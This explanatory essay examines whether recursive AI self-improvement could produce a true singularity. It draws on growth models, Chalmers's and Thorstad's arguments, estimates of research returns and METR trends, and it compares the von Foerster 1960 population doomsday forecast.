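Forethought traces this argument to Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that began modern AI research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years. He reasoned that it would halve every two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. His equations also included spending on machines. If the first year's spending bought as much research capacity as the whole human community of computer scientists, capacity would become infinite in under five years. At a tenth of that spending it would take about 11 years, and at a hundredth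 more than 21.

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument again in 1996, with the two-year doublings and the four-year limit. Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to the Extropians' mailing list, that computing power isn't the same as smartness, and asked for a more detailed argument for the doublings. Two years later, in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) said he had offered the passage only to illustrate explosive growth. He conceded that nothing justified extending the doublings forever, or assuming that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones. But he called the scenario pessimistic, because it included gains in speed but not in intelligence.

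Moravec's *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by a fixed factor. Speed then grows exponentially if a constant number of people add knowledge steadily. If computers add the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, speed grows at a rate proportional to its own square, which is r = 2 again.

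The programmer Hal Finney objected, in a mailing-list exchange titled *Re: Hans Moravec*, that knowledge wouldn't keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers would waste effort. Another participant complained that such exercises reinvent fifty years of research on economic growth. That seems fair, because economists already represent diminishing returns with β and wasted effort with λ. With β at 0.4 and λ at 0.7, each doubling takes about 81% as long as the last instead of half as long, and all the doublings together take about 10.7 years. If β equals λ, every doubling takes two years and there is no singularity.

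Solomonoff thought better coordination might let a machine with twice the capacity do more than twice as much research. People share ideas slowly, through speech and writing, but each part of one large machine could have rapid access to the information in all the others. In the economists' terms, such a gain would put λ above 1, which their model doesn't allow.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

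The power law A^r is only one possible rule for the speed of growth. Forethought considers any rule, written dA/dt = f(A). Since time is distance divided by speed, a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) of time. Adding up these times, from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity, gives the date of the singularity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the total is finite, A becomes infinite at that time. Forethought calls a finite total the blow-up condition. The speed f(A) must also stay above zero at every level, because A would stay forever at any level where the speed was zero.

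Super-exponential growth always ends in a singularity under a power law, but not under the rule f(A) = A × log A, which produces Kurzweil's double exponential growth. If A starts at 2, the time to go from 2^n to 2^(n+1) is roughly 1/n, and the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows past every finite number, so A stays finite at every finite time. It reaches 2^1,000 at about time 6.9 and 2^1,000,000 at about time 13.8.

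This rule might hold if A were the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. Forethought reports that Kurzweil preferred it to the power laws because he couldn't see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. But the rule holds only under narrow conditions. Squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back, as Moravec found, while duplicated effort or ideas getting harder to find could easily make growth slower than the rule implies.

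### Why rounds of fixed length can't do it

These equations all assume that an improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, engineers or AI systems have to design a new model, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Forethought calls the time this takes the generation time. An AI agent might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but better methods for the main stage of training take months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

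Forethought compares this to the howl of a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Steps that short hardly matter when modelling the noise, but steps of several months would matter a good deal in a model of AI progress.

Suppose every round takes a year and adds A² to A. This is the rule r = 2, which made A infinite at time 1 when growth was continuous. Starting from 1, A now goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. This growth is extremely fast, but A stays finite in every later year, because only finitely many rounds can finish before any date and each adds a finite amount. A rule that made each improvement larger would make A larger, but still finite.

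AI companies don't wait for one improvement to finish before starting the next, so in practice rounds of improvement overlap. Even with overlap, intelligence can't grow without limit in a finite time if every improvement still takes a fixed time to have an effect. For example, if the speed of growth today depends on what AI could do a year ago, then this year's growth is finite because capability was finite throughout last year. The same reasoning applies to each later year.

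A singularity therefore requires infinitely many rounds before some date, so the rounds must become shorter and shorter. Forethought proves that A reaches infinity in finite time exactly when two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. The improvements from all the rounds add up to infinity.

Forethought names the first condition after Zeno, the Greek philosopher who puzzled over how anyone could complete infinitely many steps. Rounds that take 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ years and so on meet it because they total two years. Rounds that take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on don't, because their total has no limit, which is also why growth at a rate of A × log A never reaches infinity in a finite time. The improvements can shrink from round to round, as long as their total has no limit.

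Neither condition can compensate for a failure of the other, as Forethought illustrates with two extreme cases. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, or about 2.1 years, but it never becomes infinite. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. Here A does become infinite, after about 100.6 years, but after a million rounds, or some 13.5 years, it has gained only about 14. On any timescale that matters to a forecaster, the growth without a singularity is far faster.

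Shrinking doubling times aren't enough to produce a singularity either. In the example with one-year rounds, A doubles once in the first year and nearly eleven times in the fifth. The doubling time falls toward zero, but each round still takes a year. Whether growth could become infinite in a finite time depends on how short a round can get.

### A shortest possible round

Forethought thinks it very unlikely that rounds can become arbitrarily short. AI might make each kind of round much shorter, but each would probably still take some minimum time. The rounds that take seconds cover only a small part of AI research, and they would soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stayed the same. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it doesn't need to be precise, because any minimum above zero, even a microsecond, rules out a singularity.

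Suppose the rounds in the four-year example shrink as before, from two years to one year, six months and three months, but no round can be shorter than three months.

| Years since the start | Capacity with no minimum | Capacity with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

From three and a half years on, capacity doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth. Five years after the start, it is 512 times its original level. In the version without a minimum, capacity became infinite a year earlier.

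Exponential growth of this kind could still be overwhelming. If the shortest possible doubling time were one day, capacity would double daily from about the end of the fourth year and grow a billionfold in the month after that. Growth could also be dangerous even if the curve kept the same shape. If AI made all AI research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

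### What measurements can show

An observer who stopped measuring at 3.75 years would have the same numbers for both versions of the example. More generally, Forethought points out that the blow-up condition depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and the conditions on rounds depend on infinitely many rounds. Later growth can offset slow or fast growth over any one stretch. So measurements over a finite period can't show whether a singularity is coming unless the observer already knows what rule the growth follows.

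Suppose a measure of AI, A, grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, A would still be finite on every date. Under the power law, however, rising growth rates mean that a singularity is coming.

Even when the power law is correct, the data may not be good enough to show whether r is above 1. With k and the starting value at 1, A reaches about 132 at time 5 if r is 0.99, and about 169 if r is 1.01. Only the second curve ever reaches infinity, at time 100, yet at time 5 the two differ by less than 30% after growing more than a hundredfold. By comparison, METR's published range for the time horizon of a single model, GPT-5, spanned a factor of about four.

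A measured r above 1 over a wide range of capability is still some evidence for a coming explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against one. Forethought also recommends watching whether r is changing and how far generation times can fall, and suggests that governments might require AI companies to report how long their training rounds take. A forecast that names a date for the singularity is easier to test, because it is wrong if the quantity is still finite after that date.

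### Where the model stops applying

Solomonoff didn't take the infinity in his equations literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He most doubted the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since this had depended on a succession of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. He remarked that "infinity is a bit high" and expected growth of at least a hundredfold instead.

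A model can be useful without being right all the way to its singularity. An exponential describes the early growth of an animal population well, until the animals run short of food or space. Similarly, a hyperbola might describe AI progress well for a few years and then fail. If capability rose a millionfold in those years, the model would have described most of the growth that mattered. Data can test the underlying claim that a hyperbola fits those years better than an exponential does.

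Forethought lists several limits that could stop intelligence from growing. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and would struggle to predict chaotic systems. Energy and materials are also limited, since the solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. Growth might stop sooner, because the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may use its chips poorly. AI systems could also lack training data in some fields, or flaws in the first self-improving systems could stall the process early. People who assume that an explosion would end in near-perfect intelligence overlook these limits.

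A ceiling on capability and a minimum round length would limit growth at different times. Forethought suggests that an explosion would begin with exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, rounds would shorten and growth would become super-exponential. Once the rounds were as short as they could be, growth would be exponential again, but much faster than at first. Finally, it would level off near the ceiling. This sequence assumes that each round improves capability by a constant proportion, which Forethought considers plausible but doesn't try to prove.

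In the example with three-month rounds, suppose the ceiling is about a million times the starting level, or 20 doublings. Rounds get shorter only for the first three and a half years, by which time capacity has reached 8 times its original level. The other 17 doublings come at a steady or slowing pace, and capacity approaches the ceiling around the eighth year. At the original human pace of one doubling every two years, the same progress would have taken 40 years.

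## Is there good reason to expect accelerating growth in intelligence?

The examples with shrinking rounds assumed that every round of research doubles capacity. Real research might not keep that up, so the case for an intelligence explosion needs a reason to think it would. Good gave part of the reason when he argued that if people can build an ultraintelligent machine, it can design a machine better than itself, which can then do the same. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

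That conclusion doesn't follow, because each machine could be better than the one before while the gains shrank toward nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation of AI research as enough for an explosion. Fully automated research can still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if some part of the work can't speed up.

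### The premise that carries the weight

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its best-known modern form. In Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*, "AI" means machine intelligence at the human level, "AI+" means intelligence beyond that of the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues in three steps:

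1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows that a catastrophe, or a decision to stop, could block any of the steps. With that exception, the conclusion follows from the premises, and the third premise supplies the step that Good skipped. Chalmers supports this premise with what he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

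A small departure from proportionality can limit the total gain in intelligence. Suppose percentages of intelligence make sense, and each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it. A thousandfold gain then takes 73 generations. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths of the one before, so that 10% is followed by 9% and then 8.1%, no machine in the series is ever 2.7 times as intelligent as the first.

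Chalmers offers only brief evidence for the proportionality thesis. He points out that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single moment, and a favourable one, because Turing worked before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. An explosion needs proportionality to hold through many rounds. Thorstad adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers, so greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability. Chalmers can avoid that problem by talking only about design ability, but the example would then have to show that Turing's machines were good designers, and they designed nothing.

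Even if the proportionality thesis is true, it implies nothing about time. Seventy-three generations take 73 years at one a year and about six years at one a month. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers defines a singularity as a *rapid* rise to superintelligence, so his argument also needs a claim about how long each generation lasts.

### A strong claim and a weak one

Thorstad grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level. He disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. That claim, the strong version of the singularity hypothesis, requires the acceleration to last through many rounds of improvement.

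Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis now defend only a weaker claim, that AI systems that contribute to AI research will quickly improve enough to matter for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on philosophical criticism of the hypothesis, calls the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but the weaker claim credible.

The growth equation from economics shows how much the two versions differ. Suppose λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.4 and β, the exponent for ideas getting harder to find, is 0.5. The exponent r is then 0.9, which is below 1, so the growth rate falls over time and the strong version would be false. Suppose too that AI software used to double in efficiency once a year, and that automating the research cuts the next doubling to five weeks. Each later doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, but ten doublings,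 a gain of about a thousandfold, take only about 1.3 years.

The example assumes a large initial jump in the speed of research, which is the main thing a defender of the weak version must show. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model this jump along with the returns to later research and the distance to the limits of efficiency. They estimate a 60% probability that a software-driven explosion would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into one. That claim is alarming, but much more modest than Good's.

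### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad first argues that the strong version of the singularity hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs very good evidence, because sustained accelerating growth is rare and many quantities that grow quickly later level off. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but the projections he cites have it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100.

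One commenter under Harris's summary of the paper thinks we already have evidence. The commenter argues that humans must be close to the least intelligent beings that could design something smarter than themselves, and that AI systems have become superhuman wherever researchers found a suitable way to train them, as in chess and Go. This supports Chalmers's second premise well, because it suggests there is plenty of room above the human level. It supports the third less well, because room for improvement doesn't determine how fast improvement happens.

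**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. After adjusting for inflation, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Chip researchers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014, but their productivity fell eighteen-fold, and only an enormous increase in labour and capital made up the difference. Bostrom's calculation of an intelligence explosion mistakenly assumed that roughly constant design effort had produced the doublings in Moore's law. Thorstad adds that AI researchers can't escape the problem by being more skilled, because the remaining ideas would still get harder to find.

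The growth equation already includes this objection as β, so the question is whether research effort grows quickly enough to offset it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) argues that progress can speed up even while each further step takes more work, provided that people and machines can also do more work in a given time. Research effort on chips, for example, has kept pace with the rising difficulty. Until now companies have had to hire more people to increase research effort, but the number of automated researchers would grow as the software improved. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that, in a scenario it calls conservative, total research effort could grow ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, or about fivefold a year.

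A commenter on Harris's summary concedes that diminishing returns aren't decisive, since stronger growth assumptions can always overcome them, but objects that somebody has to defend those assumptions. That seems right, and it makes the size of the returns an empirical question.

**Bottlenecks.** A process can't run faster than its slowest essential part. Thorstad observes that if nine-tenths of an algorithm can be sped up without limit and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times faster. Mining materials, building factories and generating power also take time.

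A limit of ten times would stop a strong explosion, but it would still give the weak version a decade of progress in a year. The limit also moves as AI learns to do more of the work, and it depends on how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. In Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research consists of many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. If computing power were unlimited, the most research the company could do would be

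(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what its human staff could do alone. Here σ describes substitution between tasks. At 0 the tasks have to go together in fixed proportions, as in Thorstad's example. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

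These are upper limits, and actual research would fall well short of them without a lot of computing power. The central value of σ is also only loosely connected to AI research, because it comes from a model of automation in the whole economy. Tadepalli considers values from 0 to 0.83.

Computing power may be the harder bottleneck, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) find that the conditions for an explosion depend on how readily research labour can replace computing power. If it can do so readily, an explosion requires λ to exceed β, the condition given earlier. If it can't, a fixed stock of chips limits useful research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require past discoveries to make new ones easier to find, which is the opposite of what Thorstad's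 examples show. Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate how replaceable computing power is, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. AI researchers might get round the limit by learning more from small experiments, or by choosing problems that need no experiments.

Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that as companies put more AI agents and computing power on a problem, more of the work is lost or repeated, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. In the growth equation, this would mean a low λ, perhaps one that falls as the number of agents rises.

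**Physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, chip factories cost billions of dollars, and circuits overheat if engineers push too much power through them. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet similar limits. This is true, and hardly anyone denies it, but an explosion could happen before growth reaches those limits. They are also a weaker objection to an explosion in software alone, which would run on existing chips.

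Thorstad cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance in each field rose only linearly while the computing power researchers used grew exponentially. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would accept that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows only linearly when its inputs grow exponentially, even exponential growth in intelligence needs inputs that grow faster than exponentially.

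This is the weakest of the five objections as it stands, because a linear rise in chess ratings is also an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to offer a better metric, but they don't need one, because they can leave intelligence out of the calculation. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much capability each gain in the efficiency of AI software brings, and how much extra research each gain in capability brings. Halving the unit of capability doubles the number of units each gain in efficiency brings and halves the research each unit brings, so the product of the two stays the same. Whether research speeds itself up therefore doesn't depend on the scale used to measure intelligence.

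### Estimates of the returns to research

What remains of Thorstad's case depends largely on how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If this ratio is above 1, and software gains translate directly into more AI research, each doubling of effort raises efficiency by more than enough to supply the next doubling. If it is below 1, the process slows down. In the growth equation the ratio is λ/β, so it crosses 1 at the same point as the exponent r. Many papers also call the ratio r, though the two numbers are equal only at 1.

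Tadepalli collects estimates by Eth and Davidson, Erdil and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill, and Davidson and Houlden, and adds a new one.

| Estimate | Based on | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
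| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes the evidence as mixed, with returns that could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth.

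These estimates may be too high. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that computing power grew very quickly throughout the period they cover, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from the added computing power or depended on it. Most of the estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model to a given standard, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently the models run once trained. And economists have tested this kind of equation only against growth of a few percent a year.

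Tadepalli's estimate deals with the second problem by using mainly running costs. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives the ratio of 1.07. But the denominator counts only people, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Counting the chips that run experiments as part of research effort would probably push the ratio below 1.

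Tadepalli also doubts that one ratio is enough. The standard equation implies that some large number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research an AI system does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers never grows.

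To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizon with METR's measurements of how long people took on 96 tasks. The central calculation implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that still needs people. The resulting ratio for capability is 3.45, well above 1, but the range is 0.60 to 8.22. The calculation assumes that METR's tasks resemble the mix of work inside an AI company and that research is hard to automate because of the length of its tasks. At that rate, five doublings would leave people with about 1% of the work they have now, which is hard to believe if judgement about what to work on is a large part of research.

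When Tadepalli varied all the inputs at random, both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 trials. The trials reflect how much published estimates disagree and assume the model is correct, so Tadepalli stresses that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. Growth in efficiency is the most important input, accounting for 45% of the uncertainty. None of the trials in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

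### Is AI progress already accelerating?

METR's measurements appear to show acceleration. In its January 2026 table, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every 196 days over 2019–2025, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The uncertainty ranges for the first two figures, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, do not quite overlap. If the doubling time kept shrinking, growth would be super-exponential, at least when measured in minutes of human work.

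Later measurements can't show whether the trend has continued. In spring 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above that level unreliable because its current tasks include too few long ones to distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 60.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score rose faster after April 2024 than before, and it has since climbed at a fairly steady 14 or 15 points a year. The strong version predicts a rate that keeps rising, rather than one step up to a higher steady rate. A reply under Harris's summary makes the same distinction between accelerating and accelerated growth. But the steadiness depends on how Epoch spaces the points on its scale, so it can't refute the strong version by itself.

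Neither trend isolates what AI contributes to its own improvement. Companies were hiring quickly and buying chips even more quickly in these years, and more staff and chips would speed up progress even without help from AI. Tadepalli uses an estimate that better software accounts for only 46% of the growth in METR's horizon. At the 131-day pace, software alone would then double the horizon roughly every 285 days, and people did much of the software research.

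### Can the loop sustain itself yet?

Cunningham and colleagues test the feedback directly by asking about *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which capability keeps growing faster without more staff or chips. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because some writers use it for any contribution AI makes to AI research, and others only for research that needs no people.

Their calculation follows one cycle of the loop. On their reading of the data, doubling research effort about doubles the efficiency of AI algorithms. Doubling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 4.5 points. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort again, which requires roughly 15% more research per point.

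The best available evidence suggests that the real figure is lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. At that time researchers couldn't clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain is real and came with those 16 points, it amounts to about 9% per point. Each doubling of efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 50%, and the acceleration would fade.

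The 9% is probably too high, because it relies on staff judging their own productivity and because labour is only one of the inputs to research. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

The 15% threshold is no more certain. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 2.5-fold, for the main stage of training at the largest scale, up to tenfold for the whole process. With the rest of the calculation unchanged, a 2.5-fold rate would raise the threshold to about 18%, and a tenfold rate would lower it to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but it depends on which published rate of algorithmic progress is right.

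The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic tested its models against human researchers on choosing the next step in an AI research project. Its 2025 models made the better choice 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. This is good evidence that researchers find the systems useful, though the share may have started very low.

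Stronger feedback might speed up progress only briefly. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would only become twice as efficient. AI systems are likely to do best at tasks where a computer can check the result quickly, such as making existing code run faster, and some of those gains are tightly limited. Code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. An acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI becoming far better at AI research while its other abilities improved at the old pace. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors list these and other ways an acceleration could fizzle out. They don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

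### What would change the assessment

The clearest evidence for the strong version would be progress that kept accelerating while staff and computing power stayed level. AI companies have rarely held either constant, but a shortage of chips or electricity could keep computing power from growing. If progress then slowed along with the growth in computing power, most of the recent acceleration must have come from spending, but if it kept accelerating, software would be the only remaining explanation.

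Without waiting for a shortage, an AI company could also randomly assign successive models to research teams and measure how much more each team achieved per point of capability. A result of 5% would leave the loop far from sustaining itself on nearly any published estimate, while 20% would exceed even the 18% threshold. Data on how quickly the cost of running frontier models falls at a fixed level of performance would narrow the range even more, because Tadepalli's result depends mostly on that rate. If the rate were well below the growth in research effort, that would be strong evidence against an explosion.

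One generation of models could not settle the matter, however, because the strong version is about many rounds of improvement. *From Grind to Grasp* proposes that a system shows recursive gain if it helps produce a successor that can make the next comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. The gains also have to continue along a sequence of systems. If three or four generations in a row passed this test, with improvements in the design of models as well as in code that a computer can easily check, that would be much better evidence than Chalmers had in Turing. If the gains appeared once and then shrank, as in the series that never reaches 2.7, the weak version might still be true of the year they appeared.

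## How have dated forecasts of a singularity fared?

It may take years of measurement to show whether AI research is speeding itself up, but a dated forecast is easier to judge once its date arrives. One of the oldest appeared in *Science* in November 1960, in an article titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois calculated that the human population would approach infinity around that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. The day has now passed, and the UN puts the 2026 population at about 8.3 billion, according to Pielke (2026) in *Doomsday Friday*.

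The forecast was about population rather than intelligence, but it has everything a coherent forecast needs: a countable quantity, a pattern of growth, a date and an obvious way to fail. It was also partly a joke. The predicted date, 13 November, was von Foerster's birthday, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) points out that the three forecasters didn't think the population could become infinite.

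### The population formula

Population models usually assume that crowding slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans might be an exception, because people communicate and form what they called coalitions. A larger population could then solve its problems better and grow faster still. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

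N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t is the year. In terms of the power law used earlier for machine capability, r is about 2.01, so this is almost exactly the simple hyperbolic case.

The table compares the formula with population figures. The 1958 figure comes from Statistics Times' *World population*, and the rest come from FRED's *Population, Total for World*, which reproduces World Bank data.

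| Year | Population from the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth from the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 2.71 billion | 2.91 billion | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| 1975 | 3.59 billion | 4.06 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.03 billion | 5.30 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.16 billion | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.85 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |
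| 2025 | 96.3 billion | 8.22 billion | 53% | 0.9% |

Demographers disliked the article from the start. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* two years later that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", as The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recounts. But the actual population stayed above the formula's figure until 1994, so population counts alone would not have shown the forecast to be unreliable for more than thirty years. In 1987, Umpleby's note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", correctly reported that the population was still above the forecast.

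The forecast's failure showed much earlier in the growth rate, which peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year (Ortiz-Ospina, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, 2026), while the formula requires it to rise forever. Even after the peak, the population grew faster than the formula required until around 1975, which fits the statement in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) that the divergence became evident from the late 1970s. So when Umpleby found the population ahead of schedule, it had been growing too slowly for about twelve years, but the lead it gained in the 1960s hid the change.

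### Why two thousand years of good fit didn't help

The formula assumed that larger populations would continue to cause faster population growth. The two had gone together for centuries, but then incomes rose, schooling expanded, people moved to cities, and families across the world chose to have fewer children. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The original article gave the date a margin of five and a half years either way, but that margin covers only scatter in the data and assumes that the population will keep following the curve.

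The fit was also less impressive than it looked. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If one divided by the population is plotted over time, hyperbolic growth becomes a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity. Yakovenko found such a line only from about 1700 to 2000, heading for zero in 2030. Before 1700, population followed a much slower curve, with a singularity in 3130. Von Foerster and his colleagues had joked that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years. On Yakovenko's reading, someone with perfect records in 1700 would have been wrong by about eleven centuries, because the Industrial Revolution hadn't yet changed the curve.

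Critics in the 1960s also had a good argument that the formula must eventually fail. The Week reports their point that the population can't double in less than the nine months a pregnancy takes. This limit is an example of the shortest possible round in the earlier mathematics, and it rules out an infinite population. But it would have taken effect very late. Under the formula, each doubling takes about half the time remaining before the singularity, so the doubling time would have dropped below nine months only in the spring of 2025, when about 120 billion people would have been alive. The real population had left the curve decades before. A minimum round length can therefore be a sound reason to reject a singularity without helping to predict when growth will slow.

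Yakovenko also forecasts that world population will peak in 2030, at 8.23 billion. He warns that his fit applies to the World Bank figures rather than the slightly higher UN ones. The World Bank figure for 2025 was already 8.215 billion, about 75 million more than the year before. Unless growth stops almost at once, population will pass his maximum in 2026, four years before he expects the peak. The UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

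### Dates from lists of milestones

Other forecasters have fitted curves to lists of turning points in the history of the universe, life and technology. Kurzweil's 2005 book lists events from the emergence of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, with gaps that shrink from billions of years to decades. Korotayev, in *The Twenty-First-Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, found that a very simple hyperbolic function describes this series almost perfectly, with a singularity around 2029. Kurzweil didn't know of the function, and his own date for the Singularity is 2045. The physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled a similar list, and the best fit to that one gives 2027.

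The two milestone dates, 2027 and 2029, may owe a lot to the way people choose milestones, so their agreement with 2026 may be less striking than it looks. If someone lists the most important events of 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago, each gap is a tenth of the one before. If the pattern continued, the next events would fall one year ago, a tenth of a year ago and so on, with infinitely many before today, so the singularity would be today. Someone who made a list the same way in 1900 would have found a singularity around 1900. People remember more of the recent past and divide it more finely, so a list compiled around 2000 could easily point to a date soon after 2000 even if history hadn't accelerated. History may still have accelerated, since population did, and population counts don't depend on anyone's judgment of what is important. But the milestone dates are weak evidence that anything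 will happen in 2027 or 2029.

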